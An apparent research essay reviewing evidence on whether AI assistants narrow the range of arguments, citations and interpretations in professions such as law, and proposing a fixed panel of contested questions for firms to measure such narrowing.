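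The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its own rewrite, while Moon and colleagues compared different people's essays with one another. A text can stay close to its original while moving much closer to other texts. Suppose two memos have a similarity of 0.50, meaning their vectors are 60 degrees apart. A model revises both, and each revision has a similarity of 0.95 to its original, a shift of about 18 degrees. If the two memos move directly towards each other, they end up about 24 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.92. Real revisions would rarely move so directly towards each other, but high scores for preserved meaning do not rule out convergence.

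People also use models at different stages of writing. In the polishing test, every author had already decided what to say. College applicants may ask a model for a theme before they write anything, and the themes it suggests most often can then replace their own. If this explains the difference, a firm should expect less narrowing from lawyers who use an assistant to edit than from those who use one to choose their arguments.

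Even polishing can remove information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. For political party, the average score fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Guessing would score 0.490, so rewriting removed about 40% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. Rewritten texts by Republicans were more likely to be classified as written by Democrats. The lost clues may have been stylistic, but some may have been the emphases and examples that distinguish one side's arguments from the other's.

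### Research topics and AI methods

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI narrows what a profession works on. It covers 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, of which a classifier identified 310,957 (0.75%) as using AI in the research.

For most of those years, AI meant methods such as image classifiers and statistical learning, not help with writing, and the results for the period since ChatGPT are preliminary. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about preference tuning, but it shows how incentives can reward individuals for crowding together.

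Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a vector, drew equal-sized batches of papers, and measured the "diameter" of the space each batch covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists to questions with plentiful data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

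The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics. The total range shrinks only if AI draws scientists away from other subjects, because AI papers written in addition to everything else could not reduce it. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

An AI tool can also lead scientists to study neglected subjects. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. By the same reasoning, an AI legal assistant might widen the range of a firm's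 arguments if it found obscure but relevant decisions, or narrow it if it returned the most cited cases.

### Broader reports by financial analysts

Professional documents have also become broader in at least one field. The data company FactSet, whose subscribers include many financial analysts, added an AI tool called Mercury in December 2023. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared analysts' reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after that date. After Mercury arrived, the reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. The study found no such change in reports that relied on three rival data companies.

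The researchers counted the topics within each report but did not measure how similar the reports were to each other, so the reports may still have become more alike. They also knew only which reports cited FactSet, not which analysts had used Mercury.

The broader reports contained more conflicting evidence, and their earnings forecasts were less accurate on average. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on one day. A computer model that used the same information did not become less accurate, so Xue and colleagues conclude that busy analysts had more material than they could weigh. Lawyers who receive more interpretations of a clause than they have time to assess might also make worse judgements.

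In journalism, *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) reports that AI-assisted research can lead reporters to sources outside their usual contacts. It can also leave out relevant sources without anyone noticing, because the answer looks complete and accurate. Journalists tended to treat these omissions as problems of accuracy or craft, although the omissions affect which perspectives reach the reader. The study illustrates these effects but does not measure how often they occur.

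### Changes in subject and in who writes

A change in subject matter can look like convergence. Suppose half of a firm's memos are about wind damage and half are about employment disputes. The average similarity is 0.5 between two memos on the same subject and 0.2 between two on different subjects, which gives an overall average of 0.35. After a hurricane, 80% of the memos are about wind damage. Two randomly chosen memos now share a subject 68% of the time, so the average similarity rises by about 15%, to 0.40, even though nobody has changed how they argue.

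The petition study would have this problem if some event had prompted many similar petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada but not in Australia. The effect was steady from week to week, so a single event is an unlikely cause. Qian and colleagues compare grants within broad fields, but a field such as biology contains many subjects, and their popularity changes over time. The admissions study is more vulnerable, because a new essay question can change what a whole year of applicants writes about.

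Changes in who writes can have the same effect. After Mercury arrived, the share of analysts' reports that cited FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, with especially large increases at smaller firms. Xue and colleagues adjusted for fixed differences between analysts, but those who switched may also have changed how they worked in other ways. Following the same people over time, as Qian and colleagues did, guards against some of this, but it leaves out newcomers, who may depend on AI the most.

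None of these studies compared a preference-tuned assistant with a base model, so they cannot show which part of a model's training mattered. Most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier. People who now use AI agents to draft whole documents may keep more of a model's reasoning than people who used early chatbots for a paragraph or two.

The researchers also did not count arguments. Similarity scores can miss opposing claims about the same subject. Grant proposals could therefore become less distinctive while scientists still disagreed about the same questions, or scientists could abandon a rival hypothesis with little effect on the scores. Opinion pages might be a good place to look for changes in the arguments themselves, because newspapers return to questions such as the minimum wage year after year. Researchers could extract the arguments from columns on one of these questions, as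 Kim and colleagues did for essays, and compare equal numbers of columns from before and after 2022.

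## What is known about lawyers and judges

When a court adopts one reading of a text, that reading becomes a rule for later cases, so a narrower range of interpretation could matter more in law than in most professions. There is little direct evidence on whether AI narrows that range. Legal researchers have asked judges whether they use AI, looked for AI text in court filings and tested how models answer legal questions. None of these studies compares the range of arguments that lawyers make with and without AI.

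The randomised trial with Minnesota law students measured the quality of each student's work. A similar trial could also measure the range of arguments by extracting them from each group's memos and comparing equal numbers of them. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyses more than 4.5 million federal court cases but leaves the question of whether shared tools are making cases more alike for future work.

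### How far use has spread

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, sent a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in four kinds of US federal court. By the time it closed in December 2025, 112 had replied. Most respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but 38.4% had never used any, and only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

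The 60% figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, assuming the judges who replied were typical. They may not have been, since judges who like AI, or who would rather not admit to using it, may have replied at different rates from the rest. Use has probably also grown in the year since.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0% of judges, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. According to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 1.8% (about two judges) used AI to draft documents such as orders and opinions, and 4.5% (about five) used it to inform decisions. If AI was narrowing judicial interpretation in late 2025, it was therefore more likely doing so through research, by influencing which cases and readings judges saw before they started writing. Judges used legal products such as Westlaw's AI tools more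 than general chatbots, and the lawyers who appear before them may well be using the same few products.

Only six of the judges who replied sit on courts of appeals, which write most of the federal decisions that bind other courts. In *The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence*, a post on a company's website, Reynolds (2026) describes a study that examined more than 2,000 recent appellate opinions and found signs of AI drafting. Reynolds does not name the researchers or give the share of opinions that showed these signs. Reynolds also claims, without figures, that opinions have become more uniform in style and rely heavily on frequently cited secondary sources. The post is therefore a reason to look for such changes, but very weak evidence that they have happened.

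There is better evidence on complaints, the documents that open civil cases. Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, the AI-text detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. Of the 200 from each later year, it flagged 2 from 2023, 7 from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36, or 18%, from early 2026. With a sample of 200, the share of all early 2026 complaints that Pangram would flag could plausibly be between 13% and 24%.

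The 18% covers complaints by both lawyers and people who represent themselves, so it is not a rate for lawyers alone. Excluding prisoners' cases, self-represented cases rose from a long-run average of 11% of federal civil cases to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, a study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise. The growth was concentrated in areas with formulaic documents, such as consumer credit and foreclosure. Federal complaints overall could therefore become more alike even if no lawyer changed how they argued.

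Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detection software is a suspect research method and that Shah and Levy ignored other reasons people represent themselves, such as the economy. The first objection has some support in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026), which reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which leaves a detector fewer cues for telling AI text from human text.

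The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings with invented citations, where someone had almost certainly used AI, then estimated how many other filings were closer to these than to filings from before ChatGPT. More than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined showed signs of AI drafting, up from near zero in 2022. The method may miss AI use by careful lawyers, whose edited drafts look little like filings with fake cases. Shah and Levy's single false alarm in 800 suggests that their detector rarely flags human-written complaints, but it doesn't show how many AI-assisted ones the detector misses, so their 18% is more likely to be too low than too high.

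These figures do not show whether the arguments have changed. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert (2026), writing from the defence side, says that many self-represented filings began to look strikingly similar in the summer of 2025, often regardless of jurisdiction. This is one practitioner's impression, and Colbert attributes the similarity to copied templates as well as to AI. People shared legal templates long before ChatGPT, so some of the similarity may predate it.

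### Unstable answers that can still be uniform

Some judges have asked models what words mean. American courts often give a legal text its ordinary meaning, as ordinary speakers of English would understand it. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of a trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of the word. He reasoned that models can help predict how people use words because they are trained on such a wide range of writing.

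Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios that Waldon and colleagues had written for human readers. They asked each model in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. One version asked for a plain yes or no, another asked whether the model disagreed that the person was covered, and another offered two options labelled A and B. A reliable reader would reach the same conclusion every time. The models did so in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a scenario.

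That looks like divergence, but when the researchers asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those six gave the same answer to all 138.

A model can give the same answer whenever a question is worded the same way, yet change its answer when the wording changes. Suppose an assistant says that an insurance policy covers a loss when a lawyer asks plainly, but says that it does not when she asks whether the assistant disagrees. If forty lawyers all ask plainly, they all get the same answer. If their firm builds one standard question into its software, they all get whatever answer that question produces. If half of them ask each way, their memos split 20 to 20, but the split comes from the phrasing, not from disagreement about the law. A firm that measured only the variety of conclusions would count that split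 as healthy.

Models' answers are probably more uniform in ordinary use than the headline result suggests. When asked the plain question, a model contradicted the answer it gave in most formats only 9% of the time, compared with 61% for the question about disagreeing. Few lawyers would phrase a request the second way unless they were looking for a particular answer, but Purushothama and colleagues warn that some will vary the question until the model gives the one they want.

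Differences between models don't guarantee a variety of arguments. If two firms use different assistants, the lawyers within each firm could all agree on one reading of a law while the two firms disagree. The reading a client got would then depend on which assistant her firm used.

GPT-4 was the most stable model in the test, giving the same answer in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the scenarios. Its answers were also the closest to those of human readers. But even after the researchers adjusted for its bias, its answers to the plain question predicted the majority view in only 83% of scenarios. Always guessing that the policy covered the loss would have been right in 61%.

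In one scenario, an insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people surveyed thought the policy covered this, while GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage. Lawyers who relied on that answer would agree with one another on a reading that few ordinary speakers share.

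The study provides little evidence about preference tuning, because the researchers chose base models and lightly post-trained ones, with GPT-4 for comparison. Post-training had no consistent effect on the balance of answers. After post-training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from finding coverage in 80 scenarios to none, while the 3-billion-parameter version went from 127 to 53, a more even split. The researchers also recorded only conclusions, so the study can't show how wide a range of reasons the models would have given.

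### The arguments model advocates choose

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used newer models and harder questions. The questions came from 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 submissions between them. Twenty model versions acted as judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings.

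As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis had the judge models decide the cases repeatedly without any submissions. The six versions of the largest commercial models gave their usual answer to a case 89% to 97% of the time. Human judges had disagreed on every case, and when a panel of three divides, one of the three dissents. Lawyers who each ask such a model who should win a close case will therefore mostly get the same answer. The comparison with human judges is rough because the cases were chosen for that disagreement, and it covers only who wins, not the reasons.

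These models were also somewhat unstable. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the same six versions' decisions in 11% to 18% of trials, and one small model's in 58%. A submission for the losing side, presented alone, changed the six versions' answers in only 7% to 19% of trials. So if a judge consulted one of them for a first view, a lawyer arguing for the less favoured reading might find that view hard to change.

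Suttle and Lillis sorted the advocates' arguments into four types: those based on the text of a rule, on its purpose, on how it fits with the rest of the law (systemic arguments), and on precedent. The table shows how often each advocate opened with a textual argument and which type it used as its main argument.

| Advocate | Opened with text | Main argument: text | Main argument: purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
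| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 27% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 14% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 35% | 36% |

All four models most often opened with an argument from the text and closed with one from purpose. The effective number of types among main arguments, out of a possible four, was about 2.5 for Claude and Gemini, 2.1 for GPT-4o and at least 3.0 for GPT-5.1. On the wind clause, this pattern would produce many memos that start by interpreting the word "from" and end by arguing from the purpose of homeowners' insurance.

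These figures are a weak guide to how narrow the arguments were. Two submissions can both appeal to purpose but disagree about what the purpose is. A model labelled the submissions, and its label for the main argument matched the checked human label in only half of a sample of 50. All the advocates were models, so the study can't show whether human lawyers would have relied on purpose less. Precedent was the main argument in only 5% to 8% of submissions from Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but these models worked from short case summaries. An assistant connected to a database of decisions would probably cite more precedent.

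One result does suggest that the lawyers made points the models missed or put less well. For half of the submissions, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of what the lawyers in the real case had argued. In a follow-up test, they matched an advocate that had this summary against the same model without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight differences was statistically significant by itself, but all eight are unlikely to have favored the summary by chance.

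The judge models favoured submissions that argued mainly from the text, and those that argued mainly from purpose did worst. If lawyers came to expect AI-assisted readers, they might therefore drop arguments from purpose. But Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may turn to purpose when they have nothing better, in which case these submissions lose because their position is weak, not because of the type of argument.

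It is also doubtful that models and lawyers prefer the same arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of submissions and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. The models used as judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last. A firm that used a model to pick its best memos might therefore end up with different ones than its own lawyers would choose.

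### How precedent carries one reading forward

In common-law systems such as those of the United States, England and Ireland, a higher court's interpretation binds the courts below it. If an appeals court rules that the wind clause covers damage at the end of an unbroken chain of causes, trial judges under that court must read the clause this way, and lawyers will cite the ruling instead of arguing the point again. A lawyer with another reading has to show that her case is different or persuade a higher court to change the rule.

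Courts mostly choose between the arguments that the parties make. If nobody argues that an insurance clause should mean what a policyholder would reasonably expect, the court never considers that reading. No losing brief or dissenting opinion then contains the idea, so a later lawyer could not revive it from one.

A modest drop in how often lawyers raise a reading can make a large difference to whether a court hears it in time. Among the forty unaided lawyers, five relied on reasonable expectations. Suppose five disputes about the clause go to court before a ruling settles it, each with a different lawyer for the policyholder. If each lawyer has a 5 in 40 chance of raising this reading, the chance that at least one does is

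1 − (35/40)⁵ = 49%

If an assistant lowers each lawyer's chance to 1 in 40, the figure is 12%.

If the firms then stopped using the assistant, their lawyers might recover their range of arguments on new questions, but the ruling would already have settled the meaning of this clause. Law may therefore be unusually prone to entrenchment. Research tools that rank decisions by how often they are cited would keep returning the winning reading, and models trained on later opinions would learn it as the standard one.

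The process can slow or reverse if courts in other states read the same clause differently, a higher court overrules the decision, a legislature changes the law, or an insurer that dislikes the result rewrites its policy. Disagreement between states is probably the most useful check, because it keeps rival readings in published opinions. But it would also be the easiest to lose, because lawyers in every state may be using the same few products and bringing the same arguments to different courts. The surveys and filing studies can't show whether any of this has happened, because they don't track arguments from briefs into opinions.

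### When consistency is a gain

Precedent is meant to narrow the range of readings open to a court. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, so two homeowners with the same policy and the same damage should not get different results because one had a better lawyer or an unusual judge. When judges disagree, as those in Solan and colleagues' study did over the pollution question, people whose claims depend on the answer cannot be sure of the result. Predictable readings also help insurers set prices and help parties settle. If an assistant gives every lawyer the standard arguments, the clients of weak lawyers may gain the most. On this view, little is lost if judges exercise their discretion more uniformly, since some of the differences between them have nothing to do with the merits.

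Courts' time is limited too. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (motions, orders and other items in a case's record) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Because these entries take time to handle, a judge might reasonably want fewer, better arguments.

The worry on the other side is about hard cases. Suttle and Lillis note that when the law leaves either answer defensible, society relies on a judge to form an independent view. They also write that the rule that a court must hear both sides arose partly from the practical concern that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to be right. If both sides draft with the same assistant, both are still heard, but the judge may learn less from them. Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026), in *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, ask what will happen to the training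 of students to "think" like lawyers. Lawyers often discover a second reading while struggling to write up the first, and they may miss it if they start from a finished draft.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because treating like cases alike requires similar decisions, not similar arguments. A court can hear all six readings of the wind clause, choose one, give its reasons and apply it to every homeowner afterwards. The case for consistency is strong once a court has chosen but much weaker while the question is open, when forty identical memos would mean only that nobody had tested the alternatives. Current models also do not reliably provide consistency if two homeowners can get different readings because their lawyers phrased the question differently.

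When a reading of a policy stops appearing in a firm's work, the firm can start to tell useful consistency from a loss by finding out whether anyone considered that reading. If its lawyers can state the argument from reasonable expectations and explain why it fails for this policy, they left it out on purpose. If they first see it in an old memo and say they would have used it, the firm has lost something. The firm should ask experienced lawyers who don't know where the reading came from, because people tend to defend what they have already written.

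Agreement should also survive changes that make no legal difference, such as the order of the two sides or the brand of assistant, but not changes that are legally relevant. If the policy covered damage "caused solely and directly by" wind instead of damage "from" wind, the argument for a chain of causes would be much weaker, and good memos would show this. The filings that Colbert describes fail this test because they repeat the same arguments whatever the jurisdiction. The three models that gave one answer to all 138 insurance scenarios also fail it.

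## How an institution could detect narrowing before it sets in

A firm must notice that an interpretation is disappearing from its lawyers' work before it can ask whether they dropped it on purpose. This is easiest to notice while some lawyers still remember the interpretation and some memos still contain it.

Entrenchment would gradually remove both. A partner saves a well-written AI-assisted memo as a template, and the next lawyer starts from it. Reviewers who have approved the chain-of-causes argument many times approve it more readily than an argument they have never seen. Junior lawyers learn to read policies from the memos on file. All of this could continue after the firm cancelled its AI subscription. Meanwhile, developers may train new models on filings and opinions that came out of AI-assisted work.

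Assistants that search a firm's own files could speed up narrowing. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which a model's answers lost their variety when it retrieved documents it had written. It also warns that articles people write themselves may have the same effect if the substance comes from a model. A firm therefore can't protect its archive just by removing AI-written text. It would also have to record whether each lawyer consulted the assistant before choosing an argument.

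### What the formal models assume

Several formal models describe parts of this process. In each, a loss persists for a different reason, so a firm needs to know which assumptions fit its work.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models a community whose members choose between traditional research, which can turn up rare knowledge, and AI-assisted research, which is cheaper but misses whatever lies far from the centre. In the default version, a 20% discount on AI-assisted research left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. Members see what each kind of research has recently earned, so some go back to traditional research when rare knowledge becomes valuable. The loss keeps growing only if each new generation mistakes the range it inherits for the full range. In a law firm, that generation would be junior lawyers who have read only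 AI-assisted memos and don't know that anyone ever argued from a policyholder's reasonable expectations.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a feedback loop. A group of people and one AI adviser all try to estimate the same unknown number. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion. She therefore counts that opinion twice, and the adviser then learns from her inflated confidence. With N − 1 people and one adviser, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

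(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is how much weight the adviser gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the adviser's, where 1 means as much as her own. With forty lawyers, each round trip multiplies the old evidence by 40 × λ₁ × λ₂. If that number is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence can correct it. This happens when the product of the two weights exceeds 1/40, so two equal weights of 0.16 are enough.

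The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because the model assumes that the adviser keeps learning from the same people, that those people never talk to one another, and that nobody takes the echo into account. If a firm's contract forbids the vendor to train on its memos, λ₁ may be close to zero and the loop may not form. An assistant that retrieves the firm's past memos could still create the loop.

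Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety tended to turn downward when a new version of a model arrived. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. It concerns the concepts people mention to a chatbot, which may change without any change in how people argue.

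A firm's lawyers might also keep using an assistant because it helps each of them individually, even if it harms the group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a version of this for hiring. Two firms take turns, in random order, to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates using its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse candidates than if both had used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same list, although a fresh ranking would on average have found someone better.

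Independent judgement is useful in legal argument as well as in hiring, although two lawyers can use the same argument and two employers can't hire the same candidate. Suppose a lawyer working alone finds the strongest reading 60% of the time and an assistant finds it 70% of the time. Each of two lawyers would individually do better with the assistant. But if they work independently, at least one of them finds the reading 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), compared with 70% if both adopt the assistant's answer. The harm also depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

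Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI affects the effort people put into learning. A junior lawyer who researches the wind clause for a client also learns how courts reason about causes, and some of that knowledge reaches her colleagues. An assistant that supplies the answer gives her less reason to do the research. In the model, if people cut their effort sharply and the assistant is accurate enough, shared knowledge can pass a tipping point and eventually disappear. The Stone Center's summary of the work, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), adds that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge but does not eliminate it. Law requires such training, so a complete collapse is less likely there. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the central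 result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. Their model also concerns how much a community knows, which could fall without its members becoming more alike.

None of this establishes that narrowing will become permanent in any real profession, but the research suggests what might prevent it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reviews simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can copy an AI system or learn independently. Easy copying brought the population no lasting benefit unless people relearned for themselves when a copied answer failed. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that groups of different models deteriorated less than uniform groups over ten rounds of training on their own output. A firm that asks its lawyers to do some work without AI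 would preserve independent learning and collect the data it needs to detect narrowing.

### Which signals should move first

Rare arguments should disappear before common ones, even if nobody prefers the common ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show this for models that learn from earlier models' output. Each generation learns from a finite sample, so an item too rare to appear in that sample is lost to later generations. They call this loss of rare items early collapse, and use late collapse for the stage when the output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

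The same arithmetic applies to people who copy from a file of old memos. If each of next year's forty lawyers copies the argument from a randomly chosen memo by one of the forty unaided lawyers, the argument that only one unaided lawyer made has a 36% chance of vanishing in the first year (0.975⁴⁰). An argument that two made has a 13% chance, and one that five made has a 0.5% chance. The most popular argument is very unlikely to vanish. An assistant that favours common arguments would make the rare ones vanish sooner.

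Repeated sub-arguments should also appear early, because a lawyer who keeps her own conclusion can still adopt the reasons that models tend to repeat in their drafts. Citations may change early too, because research comes before drafting and is the most common use of AI among the federal judges Jaitley and colleagues surveyed.

Narrowing should show up late in case outcomes. Suppose 5% of memos rely on a rare reading, and it decides one in five of the cases in which lawyers raise it. If that reading disappeared completely, the result would change in at most 1% of cases. If policyholders win about half the time, the firm would need about 19,000 cases from each period for that change to be statistically significant. Changes in dissents and doctrine take even longer to show up, because a court has to hear a case, decide it and publish its reasons before anyone can count them.

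| Signal | Data needed | Likely false alarm | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: rare arguments vanish | Answers to the same questions from before and after | A small sample, or a ruling that rejects the argument | Mention every known reading in a footnote |
| Early: sub-arguments repeat | Reasons from memos that reach the same conclusion | A new training course or house style | Reword shared reasons or add irrelevant ones |
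| Early: citations concentrate | Verified citations from answers to the same questions | A new leading case that everyone must cite | Add long strings of marginal cases |
| Late: outcomes become uniform | Several years of comparable cases | More settlements or a different mix of cases | Settle the unusual cases |
| Late: dissents decline | Opinions and the names of the judges on each case | New judges or heavier workloads | Write brief dissents with no new reasoning |
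| Late: doctrine settles | Briefs and opinions from several courts | A legislature or higher court resolves the question | Settle cases that might produce an unwelcome ruling |

The order is an inference from the models and the arithmetic, and nobody has tested it in a profession. A top court's ruling can reverse the order, so the firm should check for a new ruling whenever an argument disappears.

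Padding is the easiest way to inflate the early signals. If every memo ends with a paragraph listing all six readings of the wind clause, coverage is perfect even though nobody has thought about five of them. The firm can guard against this by counting an argument only when the memo relies on it and gives at least one reason specific to the facts.

### Citations as a measure

Citations are easier to count than arguments because software can extract them. Two studies of scientific writing suggest that models tend to cite famous work. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the typical genuine reference from each of ten models had between 359 and 1,132 citations, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people also prefer well-known papers to average ones. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by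 having models fill in references that human authors had chosen for a known purpose. The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors'.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) comes closest to the test a firm would need. Eight experts and eleven models from three companies responded to the same blinded prompts. The models concentrated their citations on certain papers, while the experts showed no detectable concentration. Because the experts had only selected papers while the models wrote whole reviews, the researchers reran the models with instructions to give only a list, and the concentration did not weaken. With eight experts answering 53 of the 120 prompts, the study could have missed a modest human tendency in the same direction.

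The narrowing pattern may not hold in law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that newer models cite more cases per document and draw them from a broader, less canonical set. But invented cases are also becoming more common in court filings, and because each one looks like a rare authority, a firm that counted citations without checking them could mistake fabrication for breadth. The firm should verify every case before counting it, and separate binding precedents, which lawyers have to cite, from the authorities they choose.

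The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every case receives equally many citations and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of them. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) calculates it for each year to track inequality among cited computer science papers. The coefficient can fall as citations narrow if it includes only the cases that are still cited. Suppose a firm's old memos cite five leading cases 20 times each and twenty minor cases once each, while its new memos cite only the five leading cases, 24 times each. The coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0, indicating perfect equality, even though the new memos no longer cite twenty of the cases.

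If the firm includes the twenty missing cases as zeros, the coefficient rises from 0.63 to 0.80. The effective number of cases, calculated like the effective number of arguments, falls from 7.1 to 5 whether or not the firm includes them. A firm should report one of these figures, using the same number of citations from each period, and list the authorities that have dropped out.

### A fixed panel of contested questions

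Ordinary memos are hard to compare across years because clients bring different problems. A firm can avoid this by writing a set of perhaps ten contested questions and never changing them. Each question should include fixed facts, fixed policy wording and a cutoff date for the law, so that later rulings don't change the answer. Questions that have divided courts, like the wind clause, are good candidates. A consultancy could use old client problems, and a research funder could use open questions in a field.

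The panel should also include a few settled questions, such as a reporting deadline, where more variety would indicate mistakes. The firm should keep the questions and answers out of any system that its assistant can search. It should hold some questions in reserve in case lawyers start to discuss the others.

Next, the firm should have its lawyers answer the panel without AI. It should do this now because it can't recover that baseline later. If habits from assisted work persist after people stop using the model, as de Rooij and Biskjaer's review tentatively suggests, unaided answers in two years will reflect the assistant. Firms whose lawyers use an AI assistant every day have already lost part of their baseline. They can supplement it with memos from before November 2022 and answers from colleagues who have used AI least, though neither source will match the rest of the firm exactly.

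Organisations already collect similar data to study inconsistency. In an interview with UBS, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described giving many judges the same case and measuring the spread of their decisions, which he called a noise audit. In the example he cited, from research with 208 American federal judges, sentences for the same case could range from 15 days to 15 years. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a practical guide, advises organisers to:

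- get leaders to accept the results in advance and to state how much disagreement they expect;
- have everyone answer at the same time, separately and anonymously;
- describe the exercise to participants simply as a study of decision making.

A firm has an extra reason to follow the last piece of advice, because lawyers who know the firm is counting rare arguments may add some just to raise the count.

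Two experienced lawyers, working separately, then sort the answers into distinct readings. They should not know when each answer was written or whether the writer had access to AI. A memo's style can reveal this, so someone else should first reduce each answer to short statements of its claims and reasons. The starting list of readings should include some from published decisions and outside experts as well as those in the baseline. The lawyers add new readings as they find them and recheck the answers they have already sorted for those readings.

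After the rollout, the firm repeats the panel every six or twelve months. Each lawyer answers a randomly assigned half of the questions without the assistant, then the other half with it. The unaided half comes first so that the assistant's suggestions from that day's session can't influence those answers.

The firm should also give teams the assistant at different times, in random order. This would create on purpose the kind of delay that Corpus and colleagues used to study petitions. Suppose the effective number of arguments per question comes out as follows:

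| Group | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Everyone, before the rollout, unaided | 4.0 |
| Teams with the assistant, a year later, using it | 1.9 |
| Teams with the assistant, a year later, unaided | 3.2 |
| Teams still waiting, a year later, unaided | 3.8 |

The difference between 3.2 and 1.9 is the immediate effect of using the assistant, which the firm could probably reverse by withdrawing it. The fall from 4.0 to 3.2 is more worrying because it occurs in unaided work. Among teams still waiting for the assistant, the figure fell by 0.2, perhaps because of retirements or a new training course, so about 0.6 of the fall can be attributed to the assistant. This estimate may be too low, since the waiting teams read their colleagues' assisted memos. Repeating the measurement a few months after some lawyers stop using the assistant would show whether the 0.6 fades.

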